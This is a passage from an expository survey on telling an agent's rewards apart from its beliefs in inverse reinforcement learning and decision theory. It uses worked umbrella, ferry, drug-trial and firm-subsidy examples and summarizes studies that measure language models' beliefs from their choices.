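The analyst sees how often each firm opens, but not what the chain believes. If the chain's beliefs were correct everywhere, its log-odds of opening would fall in a straight line as the rival's frequency rises. The rival's frequency drops by 30 points from near to middle towns and by another 30 from middle to far towns, but the chain's log-odds rise by 1.2 over the first drop and only 0.4 over the second. No two profit figures can produce this pattern if the chain's beliefs are correct, so the analyst can reject the assumption that they are correct everywhere. This test needs the exclusion restriction, because without it, lower profits in far towns could also explain the smaller rise.

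Finding out what the chain believes takes more information. The profits with and without the rival are both unknown, so the analyst needs to know the chain's beliefs at two distances. If the analyst assumes that the chain's beliefs are correct in near and middle towns, perhaps because it has seen the rival expand there before, the log-odds give the right profits and a belief of 40% in far towns. But if the analyst assumes that the beliefs are correct in near and far towns, the same data imply that competition costs the chain 2.67 instead of 4, and that the chain expects the rival in only 35% of middle towns. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the beliefs are correct everywhere and fits the best straight line through the three points also underestimates the cost of competition as 2.67.

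A variable can also change rewards without changing beliefs. Changing the loss from a soaking can separate the two umbrella carriers described earlier, whereas handing out heavier umbrellas couldn't, because the burden of the weight is the same whether or not it rains. Suppose both people put on shoes that rain would ruin, which adds 5 to the loss. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella rises from 4 to 6 for the person who thinks rain has a 40% chance, and from 4 to 8 for the person who thinks it has an 80% chance. If carrying the umbrella has a penalty of 5, both used to take it on 27% of mornings, but now the first takes it on 73% and the second on 95%. The analyst can divide the rise in each person's log-odds of taking the umbrella by 5 to get the probability that person assigns to rain.

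This works only if the analyst knows that ruined shoes lower each person's reward by 5. If someone minded half as much, the analyst would infer that they thought rain was half as likely as they really did. The method also fails if people check the forecast before choosing their shoes, because their shoes then vary with their beliefs about rain. The analyst can't tell from the choices alone whether this has happened. An exclusion restriction is most convincing when the analyst knows why the variable changed, for example because a shop sent the wrong shoes.

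### Priors over rewards and beliefs

When no part of the reward or beliefs is certain, the analyst can estimate both together and choose the most plausible of the explanations that fit equally well. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, jointly estimate the demonstrator's reward, what the demonstrator thinks each action leads to, and what it really leads to. They choose a formula with adjustable parameters for each and look for the parameters that make the recorded actions and outcomes most probable. One advantage is that the demonstrator's choices can provide evidence about outcomes missing from the record. If an expert never takes a certain path, for example, that is evidence about where the path leads as well as about what the expert wants.

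If the formulas are flexible enough, many combinations of rewards and beliefs make the record equally probable, and the method provides no basis for choosing among them. Herman and colleagues start their search from a rough estimate of how the world works, taken from the recorded outcomes, and improve it step by step. Such a search tends to stop at a good fit near its starting point, which can introduce an unstated preference for beliefs close to the recorded facts.

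A Bayesian analyst states which pairs of reward and beliefs are preferred by giving each pair a prior probability. People seem to judge each other in a similar way. Few would suppose that someone carrying an umbrella thinks the chance of rain is 1% and puts the loss from getting soaked at 400, although that would be consistent with the person's choices.

The prior ranks explanations that fit the behavior equally well. As with a preference for simplicity, more of the same behavior can't correct this ranking. If the analyst initially considers the carrier who gives rain a 40% chance three times as plausible as the one who gives it 80%, the odds will still be three to one after ten thousand mornings of observation.

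A prior that looks neutral doesn't avoid this. Suppose two analysts both regard every chance of rain $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and both think the loss $L$ lies between 1 and 20. The first regards every value of $L$ in that range as equally likely, while the second regards every value of $\log L$ as equally likely, so that a loss between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 10 and 20. After unlimited data, both know that $pL = 4$, but the first analyst's median estimate of $p$ is 45% and the second's is 60%. Each could report a range of uncertainty, but its shape would come entirely from the prior.

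The prior that Wei and colleagues use, which favors beliefs that predict the recorded outcomes well, is less usual. A parameter $\lambda$ controls its strength. Averaged over the record, their method maximizes

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that follows from the estimated reward and beliefs, and $\hat P$ is the probability that the expert supposedly gave to what happened next. An ordinary prior counts once, so the data eventually outweigh it wherever behavior does distinguish the explanations. This one adds a term for every recorded step and never loses influence.

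The goalkeeper might think that the kicker's hips point to the correct side 73% of the time when the true figure is 80%. An analyst who knows what a save is worth to the goalkeeper and how noisy his choices are can infer the 73% from his dives. With any $\lambda$ above zero, the method of Wei and colleagues would instead settle between 73% and 80%, however many penalties the analyst recorded. $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the analyst thinks the expert is, and if the analyst is wrong, the method cannot detect it from the dives.

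The effect is different for actions that the expert never took, which the prior barely constrains. Wei and colleagues show that when $\lambda$ is large, the estimated beliefs fit the recorded outcomes closely and are close to the worst case for everything else. This amounts to assuming that the expert avoided an action because they expected it to turn out badly. Such pessimism is a useful caution when training a machine, and in simulated robot control their methods outperformed the best existing ones that learn from a fixed record. As a description of the expert, it has little support, since an expert may also leave an action untried because its results are safe but not what they want.

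## Data that separate wants from beliefs

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about a person's goals or beliefs can try to collect better evidence by changing what is at stake, observing the person in other environments, asking what they believe, or offering them choices designed to reveal those beliefs. Each method still requires some assumption about how the person sees the new situation.

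### A payment that depends on the rain

The two umbrella carriers behave alike because one thinks rain has a 40% chance and puts the loss from a soaking at 10, while the other thinks 80% and puts it at 5. Shoes that rain would ruin told them apart, but people choose their own shoes, perhaps after checking the forecast. An analyst can get the same effect with a contract, under which the carrier owes a payment $k$ if it rains and they left the umbrella at home. If a dollar is worth 1 and the precision is 1, the log-odds of taking the umbrella become

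$$p(L + k) - c.$$

Raising $k$ by 1 raises the log-odds by $p$, and raising the burden $c$ by 1 lowers them by 1. The first effect is therefore $p$ times the size of the second, even if the precision is unknown, because the precision multiplies both effects equally. Once the analyst knows $p$, they can infer $L$ from the choices at $k = 0$.

The contract is a bet on rain, however, so it has the same weakness as any other bet. Suppose the first carrier sells ice cream, is short of money on rainy days, and minds losing a dollar twice as much then as on a dry day. If we measure rewards in dry-day dollars and let $m$ be the worth of a dollar when it rains, the log-odds are

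$$p(L + mk) - c,$$

and the ratio of the two responses is $pm$ instead of $p$. For the ice cream seller, with $p = 0.4$, $m = 2$ and $L = 10$, the log-odds are $4 + 0.8k - c$. For the other carrier, with $p = 0.8$, $m = 1$ and $L = 5$, they are also $4 + 0.8k - c$. The two are once more indistinguishable at every payment and every weight of umbrella.

If the analyst varies $c$ by charging a rental fee in all weather, the fee also hurts more on rainy days, and the ratio becomes $pm/(pm + 1 - p)$. For the ice cream seller that is 57%, which is still not the true 40%.

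The contract reduces what the analyst has to assume to one condition, that a dollar is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. The loss from a soaking can be any size. This restricted form of state-independent utility is more plausible for an office worker than for someone whose income depends on sunshine.

### More environments

An analyst can also learn what someone wants by changing what their actions lead to. Amin and Singh consider an analyst who can set every transition probability and then observe a demonstrator who always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. With 16 states, the analyst first groups them into eight pairs and lets the demonstrator either stay in a state or move to its partner. Each such experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so the analyst needs four experiments to find it and another four to find the worst.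 In each of the remaining 14 states, the demonstrator then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The analyst can adjust the odds of all 14 gambles at once, so seven more experiments are enough to locate every reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and the best.

Ramsey used a coin to measure desires in a similar way. Both methods require the demonstrator to believe the stated odds. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from the worst state (0) to the best (1), and the demonstrator suspects that the best state is only three quarters as likely as the analyst says. They will then accept the gamble only if the stated chance of the best state is at least 80%, so the analyst will wrongly conclude that the state is worth 0.8.

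Few analysts have this much control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the analyst can only build walls in a maze with 100 locations, one of which has a reward of 10 and five of which have a reward of 1. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any location's estimated reward averaged more than 5. More mazes help, for example by showing that the demonstrator goes to a lesser reward when it is 4 steps away and the greater one is 11 steps away. But if the demonstrator is a mouse, it may choose the lesser reward because it prefers the nearer one or because it has not discovered the way to the other.

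Cao and colleagues prove that two known environments can be enough to identify a softmax demonstrator's reward. A single environment leaves the value function undetermined. With two, the true reward has to fit both policies, so the analyst can write a formula for the reward in each environment and set the two formulas equal. This eliminates the reward and leaves equations for the two value functions. If the transition probabilities or the discount factors differ enough between environments, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

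In the earlier example with three states and two actions, each environment supplies three numbers, so two supply six. The reward has six numbers, or five if we ignore the constant. If the analyst doesn't know what the demonstrator believes about each environment, every new environment also adds twelve unknown beliefs about how the state changes. After two environments the analyst has 6 numbers and 30 unknowns, and after ten, 30 numbers and 126 unknowns. In general, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a new environment supplies $n(k-1)$ numbers and adds $nk(n-1)$ unknowns, so the unknowns always grow faster if there are at least two states.

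This count shows that different combinations of rewards and beliefs produce the same behavior, but those combinations might differ only in the beliefs. In the umbrella example, the reward can remain unknown too. Suppose a carrier visits three towns, and the analyst finds that $pL$ is 4 in the first, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. A loss of 10 fits if the carrier thinks the chances of rain are 40%, 20% and 10%, and a loss of 5 fits if they are 80%, 40% and 20%. Any loss of at least 4 fits. The analyst learns that the carrier thinks rain is twice as likely in the first town as in the second, but not how likely the carrier thinks it is in either. If the analyst also knew the carrier's belief in one town, they could work out $L$ and then the beliefs in the other towns.

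The analyst can also use extra environments to check for false beliefs. With three states and three actions, two policies supply 12 independent numbers, while the reward has only 8 unknowns apart from the constant. If the demonstrator misunderstands one of the environments, usually no reward will fit both policies. The analyst then knows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one.

### Asking people what they believe

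The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that researchers should ask people for their probabilities instead of assuming them, and combine the answers with data on choices. If a carrier says there is a 40% chance of rain and their choices show that $pL$ is 4, then $L$ is 10.

The answer may not match what the person believes. Many people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and from this the analyst would infer a loss of 8. People may also have reasons to mislead, as when a homeowner negotiating the price of flood insurance wants the insurer to think a flood is unlikely.

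Researchers often pay for accurate answers to discourage carelessness and deceit. One common rule starts from a fixed prize and deducts an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who values money equally in all weather does best by reporting what they believe. But the payment depends on whether it rains, so it is another bet. The ice cream seller, who believes that rain has a 40% chance, does best by reporting 57%. Tsakas points out that almost all methods of paying for beliefs measure this kind of apparent probability.

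Tsakas proposes asking about something else, which he calls a proxy. His example is again the woman who would value money more if her paralyzed husband recovered. The husband is eligible for a trial of a promising drug. She knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo, but nobody tells her which he got. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. The analyst asks how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and she says 80%. The analyst can pay for accuracy here, because the payment applies only if he recovers, so it never compares money in one state with money in the other.
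2. The analyst asks the same question for the case where he stays paralyzed, and she says 40%.
3. Let $x$ be her overall probability that he recovers. Her answers have to average out to the known 50%, so $0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5$, which gives $x = 0.25$.
4. The analyst can now fill in the table below. Half of the probability belongs to the placebo, and his recovery accounts for 5 of those 50 points, so she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo. A placebo changes nothing, so this is also what she would believe if there were no trial.

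| | He recovers | He stays paralyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

The method works only if her two answers differ. If she thought that the drug had no effect, she would answer 50% both times and any $x$ would fit. The analyst can check whether the answers differ, but has to assume three other conditions. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he got, so the drug can't have side effects that matter to her. She must learn nothing about his chances from the placebo. And she must believe that he had the stated 50% chance of getting the drug. If she thinks that the chance was 60%, the same two answers mean that she gives him a 25% chance of recovering on the placebo, rather than 10%. Tsakas acknowledges that an analyst can sometimes use choices to refute these conditions but can never use them to verify the conditions.

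Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, because the analyst can look for one that makes the assumptions easy to defend. If no trial is available, the analyst could tell the woman that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan. Or the proxy could be a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. The calculation assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Tsakas writes that the method can allow for other ways of updating if the analyst has additional data on how she updates.

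Once an analyst knows her belief, her choices also show how much a dollar is worth to her in one outcome relative to the other. Suppose she is indifferent about buying a policy that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if her husband stays paralyzed. Someone who valued money equally in both cases would be indifferent only if they thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. Since her chance according to the proxy is 10%, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. An analyst might reasonably suspect from such a large ratio that one of the proxy's conditions had failed.

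### Randomness as evidence of information

A person with private information seems to choose unpredictably to anyone who lacks it. Jay Lu showed in 2016 how to recover the information from this apparent randomness, and *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adapts his procedure. Suppose the analyst can't see the harbor office's flag, but each morning offers the ferry commuter either a ticket that pays \$100 if the ferry is cancelled or a sure payment. The commuter takes whichever has the higher expected payment. They take the ticket every morning if the sure payment is \$1, on 26% of mornings if it is \$50, and never if it is \$80. By trying other amounts, the analyst finds that the frequency drops to 26% at about \$3 and to zero at about \$69. So the commuter gives a cancellation about a 69% chance on 26% of mornings and about a 3% chance on the others. If there are more than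 two states, the analyst needs tickets that pay various amounts in each.

This method attributes all randomness in choices to information. A commuter whose belief stayed at 20% every morning but who made softmax choices would also take the ticket less often as the sure payment rose. The analyst would wrongly conclude that this commuter's beliefs varied from day to day.

If the analyst also records whether the ferry ran, the method can reveal false beliefs. Suppose the commuter gives up \$90 for the ticket on 26% of mornings, but the ferry is cancelled on only 69% of those. The commuter is then too confident in the flag. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, proves that an analyst can use this kind of data to test whether beliefs are correct and identify the ones that aren't, whatever caused the error. The no-improving-switch test would miss many of these errors. However,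 Duraj's method requires the analyst to observe choices from a great variety of menus (sets of options), not just the commuter's usual two.

All of this requires a dollar to be worth the same to the commuter whether or not the ferry runs. Duraj mentions later work by Lu that handles state-dependent utility by combining preferences before a signal with random choices after it. To see why this helps, suppose money is worth three times as much to the commuter when the ferry is cancelled, perhaps because they need a taxi. The analyst finds the sure payment that the commuter considers as good as the ticket, both before and after they look for the flag.

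| | Before looking | Red flag (26% of mornings) | No flag (74%) | Average after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual belief in a cancellation | 20% | 69% | 3% | 20% |
| Sure payment as good as the \$100 ticket | \$43 | \$87 | \$8 | \$28 |

A Bayesian's probabilities after a signal must average out to the probability before it. The payments would imply a probability of 43% before looking and an average of 28% afterwards, so these can't be the commuter's probabilities. The two figures agree only if the analyst assumes that money is worth three times as much when the ferry is cancelled, and the implied probabilities then match the first row. The analyst no longer has to assume how much money is worth in each state, but has to assume that the commuter updates by Bayes' rule and expects the flag as often as it actually flies. In the ferry example, these assumptions are weaker than assuming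 that the commuter's beliefs about cancellations are correct.

### Choosing what to choose from

People also reveal something about their information when they decide which options to keep open. Someone who expects to learn a lot before deciding benefits more from keeping many options than someone who expects to learn nothing. Cheung and Wang study people who may also dislike having options, because others could later blame them for not choosing the best one.

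In their example, a doctor decides which treatments to make available, reads a test report, and then picks one of those treatments. Half of all patients are type 1 and half are type 2. The report is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. The chance that the patient is type 1 is 60% after a favorable report and 40% after an unfavorable one.

| | Worth for type 1 | Worth for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
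| Established treatment | 10 | 1 |
| Standard treatment | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental treatment | 14 | −2.5 |

Once the patient's type is known, the doctor suffers a cost of $K$ times the difference between the best available treatment and the one she chose. If $I$ is the expected worth of her choice given her information, and $H$ is what it would be if she always knew the type, a menu is worth

$$(1+K)\,I - K\,H.$$

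With all three treatments, $I$ is 6.5 and $H$ is 10. Without the experimental one, $I$ is 6 and $H$ is 8. A doctor with $K = 0.5$ values the full menu at 4.75 and the smaller one at 5, so she would prefer not to have the experimental treatment available, although it would help her patients on average.

A second doctor minds blame four times as much, with $K = 2$, but has a better test. Half of the time it reveals the patient's type, and otherwise it gives the same report as the first doctor's test. This raises $I$ to 8.25 with all three treatments and to 7 with two. The menus are worth $3 \times 8.25 - 2 \times 10 = 4.75$ and $3 \times 7 - 2 \times 8 = 5$ to her, the same as to the first doctor. Every other menu is also worth the same to both doctors. Any larger $K$ would fit as well if the test revealed the type often enough. Cheung and Wang prove that preferences among menus identify only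 the least informative signals and the lowest $K$ that fit, which in this example are the first doctor's.

Lu's procedure can tell the doctors apart if the menu is suitable. When all three treatments are available, both doctors choose the experimental one half of the time. But they differ when choosing between a bet worth 1 if the patient is type 1 and 0 otherwise, and a sure option worth 0.8. The first doctor always takes the sure option, while the second takes the bet a quarter of the time, when the test has shown that the patient is type 1. Cheung and Wang prove that whenever people sometimes prefer a smaller menu, their preferences over menus and their random choices from menus together identify both the information and $K$. The proof requires that people use the same information they expected to have, and that fear of blame affects which menu they want but not what they choose from it.

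### Identified but imprecise

The results so far assume unlimited data, and an analyst may need many observations to benefit from them. Suppose the first umbrella carrier values a dollar equally in all weather, and the analyst knows that the precision is 1. The analyst observes 25 mornings with no contract and 25 with a payment of 5. The carrier's true frequency of taking the umbrella is 27% with no contract and 73% with the payment. To estimate $p$, the analyst takes the difference between the two log-odds and divides it by 5. The 95% confidence interval extends about 25 percentage points either way, so a typical one would run from 15% to 65%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the analyst would need about 625 mornings of each kind.

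Some designs also magnify small errors. If the woman in the drug trial says 41% instead of 40% in her second answer, the inferred chance of recovery changes only from 10% to 9%. But if she thinks the drug barely works and answers 52% and 49%, the analyst would infer a 32% chance of recovery on the placebo. If she had said 48% instead of 49%, the analyst would infer 48%. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that two nearly identical environments may identify the reward in theory but make the estimate very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies.

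Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures the gap between identifying parameters and estimating them precisely. The study estimates beliefs, utilities and the softmax precision parameter together from choices. When people have to judge the options' probabilities for themselves, the estimates of both beliefs and utilities remain imprecise. Helzner then adds gambles with stated probabilities, whose value doesn't depend on the subject's own probability judgments, and proves that choices among sufficiently varied gambles of this kind identify the utilities.

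To test how much stated-probability gambles help, Helzner simulated 100 choosers with three possible outcomes. The worst outcome had a utility of 0 and the best had a utility of 1, so only the middle utility was unknown. Replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with these gambles narrowed the interval for that utility by about 0.8%, and the error of the estimate didn't detectably change. At the simulations' median precision of 1, a chooser picks the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time. Most of the gambles were closer in utility than those two outcomes, so each choice revealed little. Gambles designed to measure the middle utility might do better, but Helzner leaves that to future work.

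Using stated probabilities also requires assuming that people choose with the same precision whether they know the probabilities or have to judge them. If stated probabilities make people more careful, an analyst who assumes equal precision will misjudge the size of the differences between options.

More data can't make up for a design that leaves the beliefs unidentified. Helzner also applied the basic model, without the gambles, to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose among insurance claims to investigate and among bets on urns. The analysis described each of 30 claims or bets by 32 features, which left 64 or 96 unknown numbers in the formula for beliefs, but the choices could reveal at most 29 differences in expected utility. No amount of these data could have revealed the beliefs, so Helzner used them only to study the models' precision.

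### Language models as demonstrators

Language models are convenient subjects because an analyst can give them the same case repeatedly with different stakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do this for nine models in three domains: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, working out who is a werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each domain has 500 cases, and for each case they collect three probability judgments and 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions come with stakes, stated in three equivalent ways. For example, a model might read that it should recommend screening if the chance of disease is at least a third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet on the disease wins 2 points or loses 1.

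They then infer the model's degree of belief in each case, as a single number, and test whether it predicts outputs they have held back. It does for the most capable models. Given two cases with different outputs, the predictions rank them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they account for 60% to 90% of the variation. For the strongest models, the predictions remain accurate on descriptions of the stakes, and on whole domains, that were left out of the analysis. When such a model is asked directly for a probability, its answer has more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all its other outputs combined. Weaker models are less predictable, and the probabilities they report are poorer summaries of how they act.

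Smolin and Wilder note that a single number could encode any behavior if nothing limited how outputs depend on it, so their results assume several restrictions. The unknown fact has only two possible values. Given the belief, the 16 outputs are independent of each other. A higher belief always makes the corresponding action more likely. The reported probability equals the belief on average, with random variation around it.

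The last restriction separates beliefs from wants in the decisions without stated stakes. Suppose a model is as likely to screen a patient as not when it reports a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. If the report matches its belief, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But the model would produce the same outputs if its reports doubled the odds it acts on, its belief were only 11%, and it treated a missed case as eight times as bad as a false alarm.

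Decisions with stated thresholds can partly check whether a model's reports and decisions use the same probability scale. If a model is told to screen patients whose risk is at least 20%, its choices should switch where it reports a 20% risk. Of three models that Smolin and Wilder compare in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to this. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet. This might be a framing error or a dislike of risk, which is a want. A model that exaggerates the odds both when it reports them and when it applies a threshold would still pass the check.

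When the analyst asks about beliefs also matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each round. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. So if an analyst records a decision in one conversation and asks for a belief in another, the answer may not be the belief behind the decision. Smolin and Wilder's predictions were generally more accurate when the decision and the stated belief followed the same reasoning.

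Asking language models about their preferences has worked less well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares models' answers on standard preference tests with their play in three games that set their own payoff against fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict play, while a statistical model of preferences and decision errors fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the others. But the payoff from an action in these games depends on what the partner does, and the estimates assume a particular pattern of partner behavior. A player that cooperates because it wrongly expects its partner to cooperate too may therefore appear to care about the partner's payoff.

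## When the ambiguity changes a decision and when it does not

An analyst can sometimes do without experiments and carefully designed questions, which take time and money. Whether the analyst has to separate what the demonstrator wants from what it believes depends on how the inferred reward will be used.

Of the two umbrella carriers, Clara gives rain a 40% chance and puts the loss from a soaking at 10, while Omar gives it an 80% chance and puts the loss at 5. The expected loss from going without an umbrella, $pL$, is 4 for both, so they make the same choice.

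### What the reward is for

A machine that just has to choose as Clara would, knowing no more than she does, needs only her choice frequencies. The same frequencies describe Omar, so it doesn't matter which of them the machine is copying. Rawat and Rust point out that this copying, called imitation learning, doesn't require the demonstrator to choose well. But the machine must have the same information as the demonstrator. If it could see whether the ferry was running and copied the commuter's frequencies, it would still go to the pier on 31% of the mornings when there was no ferry.

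Now suppose that Clara and Omar see that it is pouring, and that carrying the umbrella costs 7. On an ordinary morning, each would take such a heavy umbrella only 5% of the time. When rain is certain, the log-odds of taking it are $L - 7$, which is 3 for Clara and −2 for Omar, so Clara takes it 95% of the time and Omar 12%. An analyst who has recorded any number of ordinary mornings can't tell which prediction is right.

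Someone who packs bags for Clara and Omar, and knows that it will rain, has the same problem. Packing the umbrella makes Clara better off by 3 and Omar worse off by 2.

Judging their welfare is also difficult, even if they learn nothing new. Suppose the true chance of rain is 40% and taking the umbrella lowers their reward by 3, so both take it on 73% of mornings. Each time Clara takes it, she avoids an average loss of 4 and is better off by 1. Omar avoids an average loss of only 2 and is worse off by 1. Yet both expect to gain 1. The analyst can therefore tell how much each expects to gain, but not whether someone should talk them out of the habit.

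Governments need inferred preferences when they consider a policy with no precedent. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that little data exists on what people do when the tax is lower. Gillingham and coauthors therefore estimated what car owners want and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If buyers had misjudged how fast cars lose value, the same purchases would imply different preferences, and the simulated effects of the tax change might differ.

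### Predictions that survive

An analyst doesn't have to know which explanation is right if they all lead to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when this happens for demonstrators whose beliefs are known but whose payoffs are not. As with potential shaping, behavior leaves one number per state undetermined.

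One of their examples is a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, each period of activity has a fixed cost of 5.5, and a firm that closes can sell its equipment for 10. The analyst knows the firm's operating profits and how often it enters and leaves, but has to assume one of these three numbers to infer the other two. An analyst who assumes the equipment is worthless concludes that entering costs −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. One who assumes there is no fixed cost concludes that entering costs 113.5 and that the equipment sells for 120. Both explanations fit the firm's behavior perfectly.

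The government then considers subsidizing firms that enter with either a fixed payment of 0.9 or 10% of the entry cost. The two subsidies are the same size at the true entry cost. The table shows what each analyst predicts when demand is at its middle level.

| | True costs | Assumes worthless equipment | Assumes no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm enters, no subsidy | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Firm enters, fixed payment | 90% | 90% | 90% |
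| Firm enters, 10% of cost | 90% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value, fixed payment | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Gain in the firm's value, 10% of cost | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

The firm's behavior reveals how much better it is, in total, to be always active than always inactive. A fixed payment changes this difference by a known amount, so all the analysts predict the same response. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost changes the difference by an amount that depends on the cost, which behavior doesn't reveal. The analyst who thinks the cost is negative mistakes this subsidy for a tax.

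Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that very few changes to payoffs are safe in this way for all possible transitions between states. The analyst can add amounts specified in advance, multiply all payoffs by the same number, or add the same amount to all of them. Predictions also remain valid when an option is removed, as long as the states and their transitions stay the same. They generally don't remain valid when the transitions change, although knowing part of the payoffs can help. In the firm's case, the analyst can predict the response to a change in how demand fluctuates, because demand affects only the known operating profits. Welfare is harder to determine than behavior. For some changes, the analyst can predict what people will do but not how much they will gain.

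They also show that this matters for real data on American farmland. One version of their model assumes that taking land out of crops costs nothing, which the data reject. The other uses land prices to avoid that assumption. Both give exactly the same estimate of how much land farmers would eventually plant if crops became more profitable. But if replanting costs rose in a way that resembles a fertilizer tax, the first version predicts more cropland and the second predicts less.

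All these results assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are known. If they are unknown, the analyst can rely on a different set of predictions, as the umbrella formula shows. Suppose a better coat halves the loss from a soaking. Then $pL$ falls from 4 to 2 for both Clara and Omar, so the analyst can predict their response without knowing who is who. If the coat instead reduces the loss by 3, $pL$ falls to 2.8 for Clara and 1.6 for Omar. When carrying the umbrella lowers reward by 2, Clara takes it 69% of the time and Omar 40%. The analyst can't predict which of these will happen, because the effect of the fixed reduction depends on the demonstrator's unknown probability of rain. The analyst can still predict the response to a fixed change in the umbrella's weight, since Clara and Omar carry it whether or not it rains.

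### Bounds on what an agent will do

When predictions differ, the analyst may still be able to rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. In the earlier medical AI example, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere between −40 and 80 percentage points for patients whose blood pressure is held at one level by a second drug, so the analyst can rule out neither treatment.

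The range is wide because only 40% of past patients had that blood pressure naturally. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 for half. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have done at the new level. Treatment 1 would therefore succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%.

If 90% of past patients had had that blood pressure, the range would be much narrower. Suppose 85% of all patients had that blood pressure and would have done well on treatment 1, while 20% had it and would have done well on treatment 0. Then under the new drug, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 85% of patients and treatment 0 in at most 30%, so an AI that wants patients to recover and knows these facts won't choose treatment 0. The more common the new conditions were in the past, the more the analyst can predict. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something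 about the patients has changed but not how, the analyst can't rule out any decision.

These bounds assume that the AI's beliefs about the treatments match the data and that the analyst knows its goal. Relaxing either assumption widens the range. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the true frequencies by a total of up to 10 percentage points, Bellot and colleagues estimate a range of −55 to 88. If its beliefs are accurate but it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the range is −64 to 82. With no assumption about how its goal relates to the measured one, the range is −100 to 100, and past behavior can't be used to predict the next decision. The method is therefore useful to an analyst who already has good evidence about the agent's goal and beliefs, but it can't provide that evidence.

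### Small errors in the assumed model

So far the analyst's model of the demonstrator has been incomplete but not wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if the model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

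Because of potential shaping, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to an arbitrarily large mistake. Suppose a demonstrator doesn't care whether they are in town and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the analyst thinks it is 0.89. Consider a reward of 890 for arriving in town, −110 for each further step there and −1,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.89, the discounted rewards sum to zero along every path that starts outside town, so this reward fits the indifferent demonstrator's behavior perfectly. With the correct factor of 0.9, arriving and staying forever is worth $890 - 990 = -100$, and a machine that used this reward would give up a lot to avoid settling in town. Multiplying all three numbers by ten makes the mistake ten times larger without making the fit any worse.

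An error about the demonstrator's beliefs can do the same damage if the reward may depend on how things turn out. Suppose a driver believes a road has a 51% chance of being clear, but the analyst thinks the driver believes it is 50%. A reward of 1,000 for a clear road and −1,000 for a blocked one averages zero at even odds, so the analyst can attribute it to a driver who doesn't care about the road. Under the driver's actual belief of 51%, the same reward averages 20.

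Errors in the precision of softmax choice are harmless by this measure because they only rescale the reward, but small errors in the observed policy are not harmless. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference may choose it 49.9% of the time. The distance measure doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so these two people count as complete opposites. I find this result less worrying than the other two, since serving either of them the wrong drink does little harm.

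The theorems about discounting and transitions describe the worst case over all rewards. An analyst who knows that arriving in town brings no reward in itself can reject the strange reward above. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting rewards in this way, but warn that the analyst must then be sure the true reward satisfies the restriction.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the errors from estimating the policy and the value function, assuming that the softmax model is correct. If the model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's. A narrow margin of error therefore doesn't account for mistaken assumptions about how the demonstrator thinks.

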